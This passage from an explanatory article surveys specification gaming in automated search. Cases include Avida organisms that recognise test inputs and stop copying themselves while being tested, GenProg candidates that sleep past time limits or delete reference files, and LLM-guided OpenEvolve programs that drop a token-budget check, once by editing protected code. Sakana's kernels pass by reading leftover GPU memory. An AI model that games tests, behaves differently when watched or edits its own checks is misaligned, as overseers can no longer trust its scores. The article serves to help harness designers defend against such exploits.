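If the original program, images and disk still exist, a few tests would show whether the classifier used disk timing. Each test would change either the pixels or the timing and keep the other the same.

| Change | A classifier that uses the pixels | A classifier that uses disk timing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every image with a blank one of the same file size in the same place | Falls to chance | Stays accurate |
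| Swap the positions of the cat files and the dog files | Stays accurate | Calls cats dogs and dogs cats |
| Load all the images into memory first | Stays accurate | Falls to chance |

A small sample would be enough for the first test. With 100 blank images, half labelled "cat", a guesser gets 69 or more right only about once in 10,000 tries. But a classifier could also pass by reading file names or following the order of the images, so passing would not prove that the disk was responsible. The swap is a more specific test of the disk, provided the names and order stay the same.

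If the original is lost, someone could build a similar harness on a hard disk and see whether the exploit evolves. If it did, that would show that the story is possible but not that it happened. The best remaining evidence that it happened would be Ierymenko's own code or notes, especially if they show how the program measured time and how he ruled out other explanations.

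## Reading the answer from test order and repeated inputs

A candidate can infer the answer from disk timing only if it has a clock and a slow disk, but it needs neither when the tests come in a predictable order. The test-order exploit is also much better documented, because the researchers who saw it have described it themselves and published the experiment in which it arose.

### Food, poison, food, poison

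In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. They suspected that networks made of separate modules would forget less, and tested this by evolving networks in a simulated world.

Each network controlled a creature that chose what to eat. In summer the creature met four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and in winter it met four different ones. It met each of the season's items once a day and either ate it or ignored it. A season lasted five days and a lifetime six seasons, so each creature made 120 choices. A creature that ate all the nutritious items and no poison scored 1, and one that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5.

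Eight of the network's inputs showed which item was present. Two more signalled reward after the creature ate something nutritious and punishment after it ate poison. Some connections could change strength during a creature's life, so a creature could try an item once and then eat or avoid it based on the result.

The researchers had already blocked one shortcut by choosing the poisonous items at random for each generation. If the same items had been poisonous in every generation, evolution could have built that fact into the weights, and no network would have needed to learn anything.

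Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that at one point presented food and poison in strict alternation. The evolved networks scored highly despite having almost no connections or internal neurons and ignoring most of their sensory input. Closer analysis showed that they classified each item by reversing their most recent reward.

The creature can do this with one rule: ignore the item right after a reward and eat everything else. If the first item is food, the creature eats it, gets a reward, ignores the poison, gets no signal, and eats the next food. If the first item is poison, its only mistake is eating that item.

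The rule can even beat actual learning, because a network can find out that an item is poisonous only by eating it. A learner with a perfect memory may have to eat each of the four poisonous items once, so it would make 116 correct choices out of 120. A network that alternates makes at least 119. In the published experiment, the best networks had a median score of 0.94 when the researchers penalised connections, which encourages modules to form, and 0.78 when they didn't.

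The wiring looked wrong. The best published networks had a median of 82 connections out of a possible 150, or about 36 with the penalty on connections, whereas the exploit needs hardly any. Ellefsen and colleagues had to examine the wiring because they were studying modules, but someone who only wanted a creature that ate well might have stopped at the score. The penalty would also have favoured the exploit, but Lehman and colleagues don't say whether it applied in the alternating runs.

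Randomising the order of the items solved the problem. The 2015 paper covers only the corrected design, so the evidence for the exploit comes from the later account. All three researchers are co-authors of that account. They also published their source code and settings, so anyone could restore the alternation and see whether the nearly empty networks return.

### How much the order gives away

When food and poison are equally common, an item's label (food or poison) carries one bit of information. Write Yₜ for the label of item t and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With no other information, H(Yₜ) = 1. Under strict alternation,

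H(Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) = 0

which means that a network that knows the previous label has no uncertainty left. Seeing the item can't add anything, so selection has no reason to prefer a network that looks at it.

If an independent coin flip decided whether each item was food or poison, the previous label would be useless and a blind network would be right 50 percent of the time. Ellefsen and colleagues did something slightly different. They shuffled the four items within each day, so every day still had two foods and two poisons. After a food, two of the three remaining items are poison, and a network that reverses the previous label is right two times in three. Only the first item of the day is a coin flip. On average the network is right

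(1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 62.5 percent

of the time. A real network would do worse, because it learns an item's label only by eating it. Over the six possible orders of a day, the rule of ignoring whatever follows a reward gets 13 of 24 choices right, or 54 percent.

| Order of the items | Uncertainty left after the previous label | Reversing the previous label | Ignoring the item after a reward |
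|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 0 bits | 100% | 100%, after at most one mistake |
| Two foods and two poisons, shuffled daily | 0.94 bits | 62.5% | 54% |
| Independent coin flips | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

The remaining 4 points might help a blind network early in a run, when its rivals are eating at random, but they would not let it outcompete networks that learn the items and score 0.94.

Ellefsen and colleagues tested their final networks in 80 new lifetimes with new poisonous items, but this would not have exposed the exploit if the items had still alternated.

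### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

A candidate program can use repeated inputs to detect when it is being tested. Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, discovered this with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to the science magazine Discover (2005), researchers present these digital organisms with numbers, and those that perform a rewarded task, such as adding two of the numbers, reproduce faster. Avida needs no separate fitness score, because organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

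Ofria was studying how well organisms withstand harmful mutations when mutation rates are high. Improvements in their replication rate would have obscured this, so he tried to prevent them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told the magazine.

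According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves. Outside the tests, they performed the rewarded tasks and multiplied faster than their ancestors.

Once a lineage has this trick, the test can no longer detect faster replication in its descendants. Each mutated offspring also stops when it receives the test inputs, so its measured replication rate is zero, no faster than its parent's. Helpful mutations then pass the test along with all the others. This may be why the rise came late, since stopping during the test brings no benefit until another mutation speeds up replication.

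Ofria then changed the test to draw random inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment. Organisms could no longer recognise the test, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time, for example by adding two numbers only when the first was odd.

A simple model shows why this pays. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p, and the test gives it one chance to do so. It passes if it doesn't perform the task, which has probability 1 − p. If it survives, its gain in the normal environment is proportional to p. The expected gain is therefore proportional to

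p(1 − p)

The expected gain is zero if the organism never performs the task, and also zero if it always does, because the test always catches it. The gain peaks at p = 1/2, where the derivative, 1 − 2p, is zero. At that point the organism gets a quarter of what it would get by always performing the task without a test.

A longer test reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. An organism that performs the task with probability p at each of k independent chances passes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and its expected gain is highest when p is 1/(k + 1). With nine chances, the best p is 0.1, and the expected gain is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a single chance.

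The model ignores what a lineage loses when the test deletes its offspring. Let b be the speed-up from always performing the task, as a fraction of the normal rate, and u the share of offspring that carry a mutation and so face the test. Compared with a lineage that never performs the task, this one produces surviving offspring at a rate of

(1 + bp)(1 − up)

For small p, this is greater than 1 when b is greater than u. If every offspring had a mutation, the task would be worth the risk only if it more than doubled the replication rate. If one in ten did, any speed-up above 10 percent would be enough.

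Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism that performs the task half the time can pass a short test, but its lineage still replicates faster, which the new system measured.

Lehman and colleagues' account of these experiments is first-hand, since Ofria is a co-author, but it includes no replication rates or population sizes. The magazine article shows that Ofria was already describing the experiment in 2005, so he did not first recall it for the collection.

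### Data leakage

Machine learning researchers call the general problem data leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich's *Leakage in Data Mining* defines it as introducing information about the target (what the model has to predict) that should not legitimately be available. The order of food and poison fits this definition. A score can also leak information about hidden tests if a search can query it often enough.

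Data mining competitions provide well-documented cases because the winners usually explain how they won. In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe their win in that year's KDD Cup, an annual contest. Siemens provided mammography data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 numbers. In one task, contestants had to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy, and including even one patient with cancer disqualified the entry.

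Each patient also had an ID number, which should have been irrelevant.

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more cancer cases. The pattern also held in the data they used to judge the entries. On the training data, models without the IDs typically listed about 200 patients before the first one with cancer, and models with the IDs listed about 1,100. The winners submitted a list of 1,020 patients.

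Removing the ID numbers would not have fixed the leak. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to guess a patient's ID group from the 117 numbers alone, using only spots that were not cancerous. It scored an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest group and 0.75 for the highest. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The images themselves therefore partly revealed the group, perhaps because the machines were calibrated differently. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it.

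In a contest the same year, software seems to have found a leak without help. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a task in which contestants had to identify hospital patients with pneumonia. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia code from the records, but the gaps it left, combined with one other feature, marked many records as certain cases or certain non-cases. That clue alone gave an AUC of about 0.84, while the runner-up's entry scored 0.83. The winning team scored 0.88 with the clue as an explicit feature, but its automatic feature-building system also scored 0.88 without that feature. The team concluded that the system had probably captured the leak in some other way.

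Rosset and colleagues name two common causes of leakage. One is combining data from different sources without fully hiding where each record came from, as in the cancer contest. The other is accidentally creating artificial dependencies while preparing the data, as happened with the alternating food and poison.

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, journal version, 2012) recommends careful data management followed by a "learn-predict separation", which keeps the data a model learns from apart from the data it has to predict. This approach depends on someone first deciding which information is legitimate, and Ellefsen and colleagues had not thought of the order of the items as information.

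### A correct program that relied on rule order

A candidate can also rely on an unintended regularity and still solve the task. Lehman and colleagues describe how Babak Hodjat tested EC-Star, a genetic programming system that runs across many computers, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer uses some of its inputs as an address to select which other input to output. In a common version, three address bits select one of eight data bits, giving 11 inputs and 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible cases.

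EC-Star evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The researchers suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran one of these solutions on every possible case, it got all of them right. Part of its logic was in the order in which the system's logic engine evaluated the rules.

A tiny multiplexer shows how this saves rules. It has one address bit a and two data bits, and outputs d₀ when a is 0 and d₁ when a is 1. If the rules can apply in any order, each needs to specify its own conditions, and a complete set has four. If the engine goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

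1. If a = 0 and d₀ = 0, output 0.
2. If a = 1 and d₁ = 0, output 0.
3. Otherwise, output 1.

The last rule needs no conditions because the engine reaches it only when the others have failed to apply.

The program did its intended task, so its reliance on rule order wasn't an exploit. The order was part of the engine that ran the program, so the program could depend on it wherever that engine ran, but anyone who copied the rules into an engine with a different order would have to recheck every case. The alternation of food and poison, by contrast, existed only in the test, and without it a blind network would have starved or poisoned itself.

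## Evading resource limits and speed measurements

A candidate can also raise its score by evading a resource limit or by appearing faster than it is. The best-known example comes from the program-repair system GenProg.

### Programs that slept forever

GenProg's creators explain in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) that the system assumes a program already contains the code needed to fix it, so GenProg only reorders, deletes or copies existing code. Such edits can easily produce an endless loop, for example by deleting the line that advances a counter. If the harness waits for every candidate to finish, one endless loop stops the whole run.

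In one project, researchers limited how much processor time GenProg's programs could use, but some programs evaded the limit by sleeping. A program sleeps by calling an operating system function that suspends it until later. It uses no processor time while suspended, so it never reaches the limit. GenProg may have copied the sleep instruction from elsewhere in the program it was repairing.

Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, listed the sleeping programs in the slides of a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Lehman and colleagues describe the same programs, but Weimer is a co-author of their collection, so the two accounts count as one first-hand source.

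Neither account includes the software under repair or the scores of the sleeping programs. A program that never finishes should fail any test that checks for a correct answer, so sleeping may have protected these candidates from the cap without earning them a high score. A sleeping program could score higher on a badly written test. Weimer gives the example of a test that fails a program only if its output contains a certain bad string, so a program that prints nothing passes. He recommends checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test.

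GenProg's candidates also overused resources that the team had not limited. Some allocated memory in an endless loop until the system ran out and Linux killed GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose cloud service the team used, warned that it suspected the team of sending spam. The team had prepared for endless loops during the tests but not during compilation. Endless loops occurred there too, because some programs, such as language interpreters, run their own code while they are being built.

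According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually stopped such exploits by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours.

### Processor time and elapsed time

Processor time is the time processor cores spend running a program's instructions, added up over all the cores. Elapsed time is the time between the program's start and its end. The two can differ widely.

| What the program does | Processor time | Elapsed time |
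|---|---|---|
| Computes for 10 seconds on one core | 10 s | 10 s |
| Splits the same work evenly over four cores | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| Waits 10 seconds for another computer to do the work | About 0 | 10 s |
| Sleeps for an hour | About 0 | 1 hour |

A harness that measures only processor time misses the last two programs. It can also miss work that a candidate hands to other processes on the same machine. The usual Unix limit on processor time applies to each process separately, so a candidate can keep computing by starting a new process whenever the old one nears its limit.

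Measuring only elapsed time catches the sleeping program but rewards a candidate for taking a larger share of the machine. Suppose 16 candidates run at once on eight cores, and each needs 6 seconds of processor time. If each runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions), each gets half a core and finishes after 12 seconds. If one candidate instead splits its work over four threads, and the operating system shares the cores equally among the resulting 19 threads, that candidate gets 4 × 8/19, or about 1.7 cores. It finishes in 3.6 seconds and looks more than three times as fast as its rivals, although it has done the same amount of computing.

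Elapsed time depends partly on what else the machine is doing, so a strict limit on it can fail a good candidate because the machine was busy. It is safer to limit both processor time and elapsed time, for example to 10 seconds and 60 seconds, and to give every candidate the same number of cores. The processor limit then covers all the processes a candidate starts, and the looser elapsed limit stops any that sleep.

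### A memory budget that the harness didn't check

A limit is also useless if the harness relies on the candidate to stay within it. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which it uses as it writes. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens' entries to keep.

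The researchers evolved such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system in which a language model writes the changes to each program. Each candidate scored every token and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The harness then used the RULER benchmark to test how well a model answered questions from the reduced cache.

With a text of L tokens and a fraction r of the cache to discard, the budget is

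k = ⌊L(1 − r)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 4,096 tokens and r = 0.88, a candidate may keep 491.

Two of four evolutionary runs reported scores of 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 scored by a model with its whole cache. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the tokens and saw that both winning programs had kept every token.

The cause was that the language model had deleted the expression `[-k:]`. The original code used a function that rearranges the token positions so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` then selected those k. Suppose five tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget k is two. Counting from zero, the function might return positions 0, 4, 2, 3, 1, and `[-k:]` would keep only 3 and 1. Without it, the program would return all five positions. The harness never compared the length of this list with the budget.

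Poudel and colleagues restored the missing expression in both programs and tested them again with 88 percent of the cache discarded.

| Rule | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Whole cache, no eviction | 95.7 |
| FRC, the study's main result | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV, the best existing method tested | 70.6 |
| First exploiting program, repaired | 68.2 |
| Second exploiting program, repaired | 27.0 |

The FRC rule came from a separate, short run that started from a carefully designed program. That program already scored about 91.2 with 83 percent of the cache discarded, and evolution added about 0.2. Deleting `[-k:]` therefore raised the score far more than any legitimate change evolution found in that run.

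The exploit came back in a longer run of 1,500 steps. This time the code that selected the tokens was supposed to be off limits, because it was outside the comments that marked the editable part of the program. But the standard prompt didn't include any explanation of these comments for the language model, and OpenEvolve applied the model's edits wherever they matched the program's text.

At step 1,073, the best program was a real eviction rule that scored 90.7. At step 1,264, a program that was again missing `[-k:]`, this time from the protected code, scored higher, at 95.6. Poudel and colleagues discarded that score and reported the program from step 1,073 as the run's result. Two companion runs had stalled, so this result rests on a single run.

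They propose treating output with the wrong number of tokens as invalid instead of lowering its score. A penalty would have to be very large to work. In an earlier run from a similar starting program, the best legitimate rule scored 73.4, so an exploit that scored 95.6 would still have ranked higher after a 20-point penalty. They also propose rejecting any edit outside the markers and adding a sentence about the markers to the prompt.

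The study is inconsistent about when the length check took effect. An appendix lists it among the rules for the 1,500-step run, but that check would have rejected the program from step 1,264. Perhaps the researchers wrote the rule down before the harness enforced it.

The final rule also leaves a loophole. FRC keeps or discards tokens in chunks of 20, so it can't always match the budget exactly, and the researchers let the chunk-selecting code determine how many tokens such programs keep. As they describe the rule, a program that kept every chunk would pass the check unless the selecting code is protected. Limiting programs to the budget plus one chunk, here 511 tokens, would allow for the rounding and prevent this exploit.

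### Evolving a faster training program

When programs are scored on speed, timing has to be accurate as well as hard to evade. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved programs for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 or less as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on.

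The harness gave each program the score

score = average time per training step × final validation loss

where a lower score is better. The formula alone is easy to game. A model that has learned nothing and rates all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely has a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8, which is 3.3 times the target. A program whose steps took less than 30 percent of the normal time would get a better score even if it learned nothing. The number of steps doesn't enter the formula either, so a program can improve its score with many short steps that take longer in total. Jin and colleagues used the loss target and the total training time to judge the final results, which exposes both tricks, but the score still determined how the search compared programs.

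Because the language model could edit any part of the code, Jin and colleagues added several guards against cheating:

- The harness sets the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation sequences itself, overriding whatever the program chose. Otherwise a program could shrink the work or train on the test.
- It supplies its own loss function. Otherwise a program could simply report a loss of zero.
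- It protects the masks, which hide later words and other documents from the model. A model that can see the next word doesn't need to predict it.

The researchers call the first guard run-time injection, because the harness inserts the values when it runs the program. If a program reduces the validation text to 1,000 tokens, the harness sets the proper value afterwards, and the edit has no effect. This works only if the rest of the program reads the injected value. Catching a program that wrote 1,000 directly into its validation loop would require another check. Keeping the loss function fixed also rules out real improvements to the loss, a drawback the researchers accepted.

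The guards they list don't include the timer, though the contest's history shows why it matters. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's description, the first 10 training steps used to be untimed so that the GPUs could warm up. Contestants could also use a compiler setting that spent about 25 minutes optimising the code before the clock started and saved about 3 seconds afterwards. Both were within the rules, but they moved work outside the timed period. In early 2025 the organisers replaced the untimed steps with a warm-up on dummy data, which added 0.85 seconds to the timed run, and banned the setting. The record at the time rose from 176.0 to 179.8 seconds with the same training method.

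Jin and colleagues started from the leading program of August 2025 and generated about 900 variants with OpenAI's o3 model. The best finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the starting record. Its main change was to store some large weight matrices in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, a legitimate way to save time. Shorter runs with three other models produced best times between 173.28 and 174.78 seconds.

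The gain is 2.5 seconds, or 1.4 percent. The body of the paper describes no repeat timings and doesn't specify whether the 175.2 seconds was measured on the same machine. Differences between machines can be proportionally larger than this gain. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a blog post about a later record, reports that code with a record time of about 81.8 seconds took 80.40 seconds on a machine with H200 GPUs, which is 1.7 percent less.

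The result was also out of date when the paper appeared in December 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the contest record was 2 minutes 20 seconds by about October. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists four official records credited to AI agents, and this result is not among them. By March 2026 the record was about 1 minute 26 seconds.

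### Selecting on timing noise

Even an unbiased timer misleads a search that keeps the fastest reading. Suppose 1,000 programs all take exactly 100 seconds, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The search will keep the program with the lowest reading, although it is no faster than the others.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that none of n readings is more than x standard deviations too fast is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Among 1,000 readings, there is an even chance that at least one is more than 3.2 standard deviations too fast, and the fastest is on average 3.24 standard deviations too fast. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the winner therefore appears to take about 93.5 seconds instead of its real 100.

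| Equally fast programs | Average lead of the luckiest, in standard deviations | With 2% noise | With 0.14% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Reducing measurement noise helps much more than shrinking the search. The last column uses a real noise figure from *modded nanoGPT WR*, which reports repeated timings of 80.40 ± 0.11 seconds. If the 0.11 is a standard deviation, the noise was 0.14 percent.

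With noise that low, luck among 900 programs would explain a gain of about 0.8 seconds in Jin and colleagues' experiment, less than a third of the gain they found. With 2 percent noise, the best time measured among just 10 programs as fast as the old record would typically have been more than 5 seconds below that record. So unless nearly all the variants were slower than the record, the noise was probably well under 2 percent and the improvement is probably real.

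A lucky reading can also make an evolutionary algorithm reject later improvements. Suppose the harness stores the 93.5 seconds as the time to beat, and a mutation then produces a program whose true time is 97 seconds. The new program is better, but the search will usually reject it, because only about one reading in 25 falls at least 3.5 seconds below the true time.

Timing each program only once also favours programs whose running times vary widely. A program that averages 102 seconds with a standard deviation of 4 seconds finishes in under 93.5 seconds about 1.7 percent of the time. A program that averages 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds does so about 0.06 percent of the time, so the slower program is nearly 30 times as likely to beat a record of 93.5 seconds.

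### Re-timing on fresh runs

Running the winner again and discarding the reading that selected it corrects for lucky readings. The new errors are independent of the old one, so a program that takes 100 seconds will average 100 seconds in the new runs, whatever its first reading was. Including the first reading in the average would bring back part of its error.

How many fresh runs are needed depends on the noise. If two programs each run m times with noise s, the difference between their average times has a standard error of

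s√(2/m)

If two programs are each timed m times and the timings have standard deviation s, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/m). We can be fairly sure of a difference d if it is at least three times this standard error, so m must be at least 2(3s/d)². With 2 percent noise, confirming a 1 percent improvement takes 72 runs of each program. With 0.14 percent noise, one run of each is enough by this formula, though a few more would show whether the noise is really that low.

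The program that holds the old record also needs to be rerun on the same machine, preferably alternating with the new program, so that changes in temperature or load affect both.

Re-timing several finalists and publishing the best result still overstates the winner's speed, though by less. If 20 equally fast finalists each get 10 fresh runs, the noise in each average falls from 2 percent to 0.63 percent, but the luckiest still looks about 1.2 percent faster than it is. The researchers should use those runs only to choose the winner, then time the winner again and report the new result.

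Speedrun contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss is 3.28 or less. The rules, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, set no such standard for run time, although time determines the ranking.

Rerunning the evaluation corrects for lucky scores but not for exploits, because an exploit works on every run. A program that does its work before the timer starts will appear just as fast each time, and so will a cache eviction rule that never evicts anything.

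## Tampering with reference files, leftover memory and credit records

Some exploits rely on what stays on the machine after a program has run, such as a file, a block of memory or a record of which program discovered what. A candidate program can use these leftovers to change other candidates' scores or to score well on another program's work.

### The deleted target files

In one set of GenProg experiments, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates with perfect scores suddenly appeared. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers inspected them and found them still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the harness then gave it and its peers perfect scores.

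Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Weimer, who also tells the story, gives the harness code, but an ordinary way of comparing files would have this effect. The Unix program `diff` prints the lines on which two files differ, so a harness might count those lines:

```
difference = 0
for each test:
    run the candidate and save its output in your-output.txt
    difference += number of lines that diff prints
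                  for your-output.txt and trusted-output.txt
score = -difference
```

If `trusted-output.txt` is missing, `diff` prints an error message to standard error and nothing to standard output, so the count is zero, as it is for a perfect match. `diff` returns exit status 0 if the files match, 1 if they differ and 2 if an error occurs, but this harness ignores the status.

A harness could also make the mistake by treating a missing file as empty text, so that only a candidate that prints nothing would match. Weimer's summary of the exploit, "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing", fits this version. But the line count better explains why the candidate's peers also got perfect scores, unless they were so broken that they printed nothing too.

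It was normal to store the expected outputs where candidate programs could access them. In a GenProg exercise from UMass, for example, they are files in the same folder as the faulty program and its test script.

Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the deletion, but that paper doesn't mention it. The account is still first-hand, because Schulte and Weimer co-authored the later collection.

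The 2010 paper shows how a repair tool could delete files. This version of GenProg edited assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Mutation copied, deleted or swapped instructions without changing their contents. A program that cleans up its temporary files contains a call that deletes whichever file is named, and a misplaced instruction could pass it another file's name.

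Schulte and colleagues knew that mutated programs could run arbitrary code, so they tested these candidate programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to protect the real one. A virtual machine doesn't protect target files stored inside it with the candidates. They also left out two programs, atris and flex, because their tests didn't sufficiently isolate badly behaved candidates. Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues, who later repaired programs on Nokia smartphones, called sandboxing "crucial".

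The 2010 experiments used populations of 40. If the harness tests 40 candidates in random order and one deletes the reference files, that candidate and all those tested after it get perfect scores, which is about 20 candidates on average. In the next generation, all 40 get perfect scores. Tournaments between them then pick winners at random, so the candidate that deleted the files gains no lasting advantage. It is the first in testing order with a perfect score, though, so a log of the order would identify it.

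### Exploits that need no shared state

The GenProg repair that made a sorting program always return an empty list looks similar, because there too an absence counted as success. The test may have looked something like this:

```
for i from 1 to length(output) - 1:
    if output[i] > output[i + 1]: fail
pass
```

With an empty list the loop never runs, so the test passes, and no other candidate's score changes.

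Weimer describes an even earlier case of the same kind. GenProg had to repair nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the five ordinary tests covered POST requests, so GenProg removed the POST feature. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a good repair.

Le Goues and colleagues note that researchers now often check repairs with separate tests that the search never used. Such tests would catch the empty list and the peers of the file-deleting candidate, but they would miss that candidate itself if it could delete the new answers too.

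In another case, GenProg's wrapper and the test harness of the programming language PHP interpreted a program's exit status differently. GenProg produced a program that always crashed, which the wrapper recorded as a pass. Weimer blames bit shifting without giving details, but the usual mistake is to check the exit code and ignore the signal that killed the program. Unix reports both in one number, with the exit code in the upper eight bits and the signal in the lower bits. An illegal memory access is signal 11, and a flag for a saved memory dump can add 128, making 139. A wrapper that keeps only the upper bits divides 139 by 256, rounds down to 0, and treats that as success.

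### A heuristic that signed other heuristics' discoveries

A much older case involves a record of credit instead of a file. Lenat (1983) describes Eurisko, a program that looked for new ideas in eight fields, including number theory, naval fleet design and three-dimensional computer chips. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next, and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical score called Worth. Eurisko was not an evolutionary algorithm in the usual sense, because its own heuristics produced the changes, but heuristics with a high Worth had more influence on the search.

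According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, Eurisko also recorded where each concept came from, in a slot labelled "My Creator". At first every slot contained Lenat's name, but more and more came to hold the name of a heuristic.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached nearly the maximum Worth (999). Lenat's team was excited but could not see what H59 did so well. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

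For example, suppose five heuristics each make two good conjectures. H59 signs all ten, so a system that counts signatures gives it five times as much credit as any real discoverer. If Eurisko instead split the credit for each conjecture equally among its listed discoverers, H59 would get half of all the credit and the real discoverers would lose half of theirs.

A fix was hard to find because Eurisko could modify its own control structure, which Lenat had stored with the rest of its knowledge. A heuristic could therefore have changed any ordinary safeguard. Lenat finally put the credit code in a part of the system that heuristics could not alter.

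This stops a heuristic from directly putting its name on other heuristics' work. A heuristic could still make a trivial change to a good conjecture and submit the result as its own, because the protected code would correctly credit it under the rules.

Lenat's account is first-hand, and later versions differ slightly. For instance, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that the heuristic listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would make Eurisko use it more often.

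### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for speeding up code on graphics processors (GPUs), described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). The system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, into kernels (functions that run on a GPU) for CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform. An evolutionary search then looked for faster versions that still gave the right results.

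Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company released the kernels, so outsiders could test them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code.

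Sakana posted a correction on 22 February, two days after the date of its report. The page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces the post, in which the company thanks the user main_horse for finding that the system had "cheated". The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

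### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

The correction doesn't explain the memory exploit further, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one that fits. Sakana's tests came from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways language models cheat on these tasks, including a kernel that does nothing and passes because the harness reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

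PyTorch makes this possible because it reuses GPU memory. When a program has finished with a block, PyTorch keeps the block and gives it to the next request of a suitable size, usually without erasing it. A harness could fall into the trap like this:

```
expected = reference(x)            # right answer, in block A
saved = copy of expected in the computer's main memory
free expected                      # block A keeps its contents
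result = candidate(x)              # receives block A, writes nothing
pass if result is close to saved
```

The product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 64 MiB in 32-bit precision. If the candidate allocates an output of the same size, it may get the block the reference has just used, with the correct product still in it. It then returns the right answer in almost no time, and the harness records a huge speed-up.

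A calculation could have exposed some of these results. Multiplying two such matrices by the ordinary method takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU performs at most about 67 trillion a second in 32-bit precision, so the multiplication takes at least 2 milliseconds. If PyTorch needed 3 milliseconds, a 50-fold speed-up would require 34 times the chip's maximum speed.

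### Speed-ups from flawed tasks

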